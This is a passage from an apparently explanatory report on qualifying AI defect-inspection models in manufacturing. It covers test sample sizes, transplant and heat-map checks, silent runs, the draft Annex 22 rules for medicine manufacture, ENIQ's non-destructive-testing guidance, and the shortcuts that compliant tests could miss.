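Even at station A, with 5 misses in 200, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. A manufacturer that can accept only 1% needs a larger test.

The simplest case is a test with no misses. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* defects is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *m* = 1%, that chance is 4.9%. So if a model catches all 300 defects, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For *n* defects and no misses, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/*n*. The table shows how many defects a test needs if it allows for a few misses.

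| Misses in the test | To support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,290 |

A good model will often fail the smallest test, which allows no misses in 299 defects. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. A team that expects its model to be near the limit should plan a larger test and fix the permitted number of misses in advance. Adding parts after each miss until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the stated confidence.

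The calculation assumes independent defects, so 300 photographs of 30 damaged parts do not count as 300 defects. It also applies only to the conditions in the test. If all 300 defects came from station A, the test does not measure performance at station B. With paired imaging, the same 300 parts can supply a full test at every station.

A larger sample does nothing about a cue that all the defective parts share, such as an inspector's tag.

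### Transplanted defects and heat maps

Transplanting adds a defect to an image, whereas masking removes one, and has different weaknesses. A technician cuts a scratch out of one image and pastes it into an image of a good part taken at another station. As a control, the technician also pastes a patch of undamaged surface of the same size in the same spot. If the scratch raises the defect score and the control does not, the model is responding to something in the scratch patch. If neither changes the score, the model may be relying on the rest of the image, although a clumsy paste could also hide the scratch.

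The patch keeps the noise and sharpness of its original camera, so the technician should transplant patches in both directions, from A to B and from B to A, and also between images from the same station. A model that responds only to patches from A may have learned to recognize A's camera rather than the scratch.

Heat maps come late in the plan because they need another test to confirm them. In one of HVM Catapult's cases, PatchCore inspected woven composite fabric and separated defective images from good ones with an area under the ROC curve of 96%, but its heat maps separated defective pixels from the rest with an area of only about 81%. The evaluators suspected that the model was using something other than the defects. The gap makes that suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because outlining a defect is a different task from flagging an image. Replacing the defects in the images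 with sound fabric would test the suspicion directly.

The other case is a detector that the defence and aerospace company Thales developed to check whether bolts are in place. Its heat maps were nearly ideal, with high values on the bolts, and the evaluators gave it 100% for explainability. But its performance dropped by 83% in bright light and by 98% on images of normal sharpness. The evaluators judged it unsafe for production, though a team that reviewed only the heat maps would have approved it.

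The bolt detector also shows why release limits should apply to the worst condition. It scored 81% overall for consistency across operating conditions, despite those two collapses.

### Running beside the existing inspection

In a silent run, the model judges every part, but the existing inspection still decides whether it passes. The inspectors should not see the model's verdicts. ENIQ, a European network that develops guidance for inspecting nuclear plants, warns in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) that a model's results can influence a person's analysis even when that analysis is supposed to be independent.

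The length of the run depends on how rare defects are. Collecting 300 defects takes about 30,000 parts if 1% are defective, and about 300,000 if 0.1% are. The run should also last through at least one change of material batch. The fabric detector performed very badly on new examples of normal cloth, and HVM Catapult's evaluators concluded that a routine batch change could have set off mass false alarms.

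When the model and the existing inspection disagree, a second inspector can examine the part without knowing which of them flagged it. Defects that both miss are harder to find. If the team checked 300 of the roughly 29,700 parts that both passed and found no defects, the defect rate among the parts that both passed could still be 1%, or almost 300 missed defects. Adding known defective parts to the production line is more efficient, as long as they are unmarked and the team also reinserts good parts in the same way.

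ENIQ recommends watching the false alarm rate as an early warning. Good parts far outnumber defective ones, so a model given unfamiliar data has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a defect. But the rate won't rise if a change makes every part look more normal, as the cleaner images did in the resizing experiment, so an unexplained fall in alarms deserves as much attention as a rise.

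The team should also break down the results by station. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives an example with text instead of images. A drug company used a model to grade the risk of production incidents, and staff approved each grade individually. Reviewers later compared months of results by site and noticed that one site never received a high grade, although some of its incidents should have. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at the other site, which packaged medicines.

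### The European draft rules for medicine manufacture

The most detailed official requirements relevant to this plan are in *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicine inspectorates. The annex would extend the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) to AI. It covers models whose output directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which would include a model that rejects damaged vials. Such a model must be frozen and always give the same output for the same input.

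The annex is not yet in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported in February that the public consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected a final text by the end of the year. By June, the expected publication date had moved to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026). Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a draft, so the wording may change.

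Several of the draft's requirements match steps in the plan:

- **Subgroups.** Where applicable, the company divides the expected inputs by characteristics such as site, equipment and type of defect. The test data must cover every subgroup, with enough items in each for adequate statistical confidence.
- **Independent test data.** Developers must never have had access to the test data. Physical objects used in the final test must not have served in training or validation, unless the features are independent.
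- **Limits set in advance.** An expert in the process approves the acceptance criteria before testing. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
- **Review of features.** The system records which features contributed to each decision, with heat maps or similar tools where applicable, and somebody reviews them before the company approves the results.
- **Changes after release.** The company evaluates whether any change to the model, the system or the process calls for a retest, and monitors performance for effects such as deteriorating light.

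The model has to match the old process, so a company first has to measure how well its current inspectors perform. A paired test works for this too, with the inspectors in place of station A and the model in place of station B.

### Qualifying models for non-destructive testing

Non-destructive testing looks for flaws without harming the part, often with ultrasound. ENIQ wrote its guidance for nuclear plants in service but considers the principles applicable to manufacturing. The guidance combines a technical justification, a written case for why the system works, with practical trials. The training data must contain representative examples of both flaws and sound material, and must be free of any bias that could harm the results.

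An independent qualification body designs and holds the final test data. ENIQ recommends a blind trial, in which no information about those data reaches the developers or the model beforehand. The trial should include especially difficult flaws, and ENIQ suggests that for machine learning these may include types that were rare in the training data. The guidance is still in its first issue, but in May 2026 ENIQ added it to the table of recommended practices in its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing*.

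Plants already use models that have gone through such a process. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports the first use of machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, at the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden. In the United States, NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) shows that the nuclear regulator and the industry discussed developing a qualification protocol in January. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, evaluated commercial models for the regulator and found that one model detected every flaw but raised more false alarms than another, which missed some flaws.

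Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers inspection in marine, offshore and other industries, but it is advisory and does not replace existing qualification rules.

### What a compliant test could still miss

Neither the draft annex nor ENIQ's guidance requires a company to check whether equipment predicts the label, to run a background-only test or to photograph the same parts on two stations. ENIQ's ban on harmful bias covers shortcuts in principle, but the guidance specifies no test for them. It concentrates on overfitting, which it defines as good performance on development data and poor performance on unseen defects. Testing on new defects reveals overfitting, but not a shortcut if the qualification body records all its flawed samples in one session and all its sound ones in another.

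The annex's subgroups come closer, but the choice of measure matters. In the example of two production lines, the model that read only the line was 90% accurate on each, although it missed every defect on line B. PIC/S lists accuracy as a suitable measure, yet if the existing inspection were 88% accurate on both lines, this model would appear better on both. The draft also lists sensitivity (another name for recall), which would reveal the failure if the company calculated it for each line.

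The rule on physical objects prevents a model from scoring well by recognising individual parts, but the model could still recognise the tray, since new parts can sit in the same tray as the old ones. A company could follow the rule and still not test the model on equipment that was absent from training.

Reviewing the features a model uses is the draft's most direct safeguard against shortcuts, but it relies on the weakest evidence in the plan. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps are misleading, so reviewers could reject a sound model or approve a flawed one.

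The draft requires test data to reflect all common and rare variations within the intended use. A company would cover much of the plan by listing lamps, cameras and stations among those variations and testing each with both good and defective parts. If it lists only product and defect types, it could leave the effect of equipment changes untested until a lamp fails in use.
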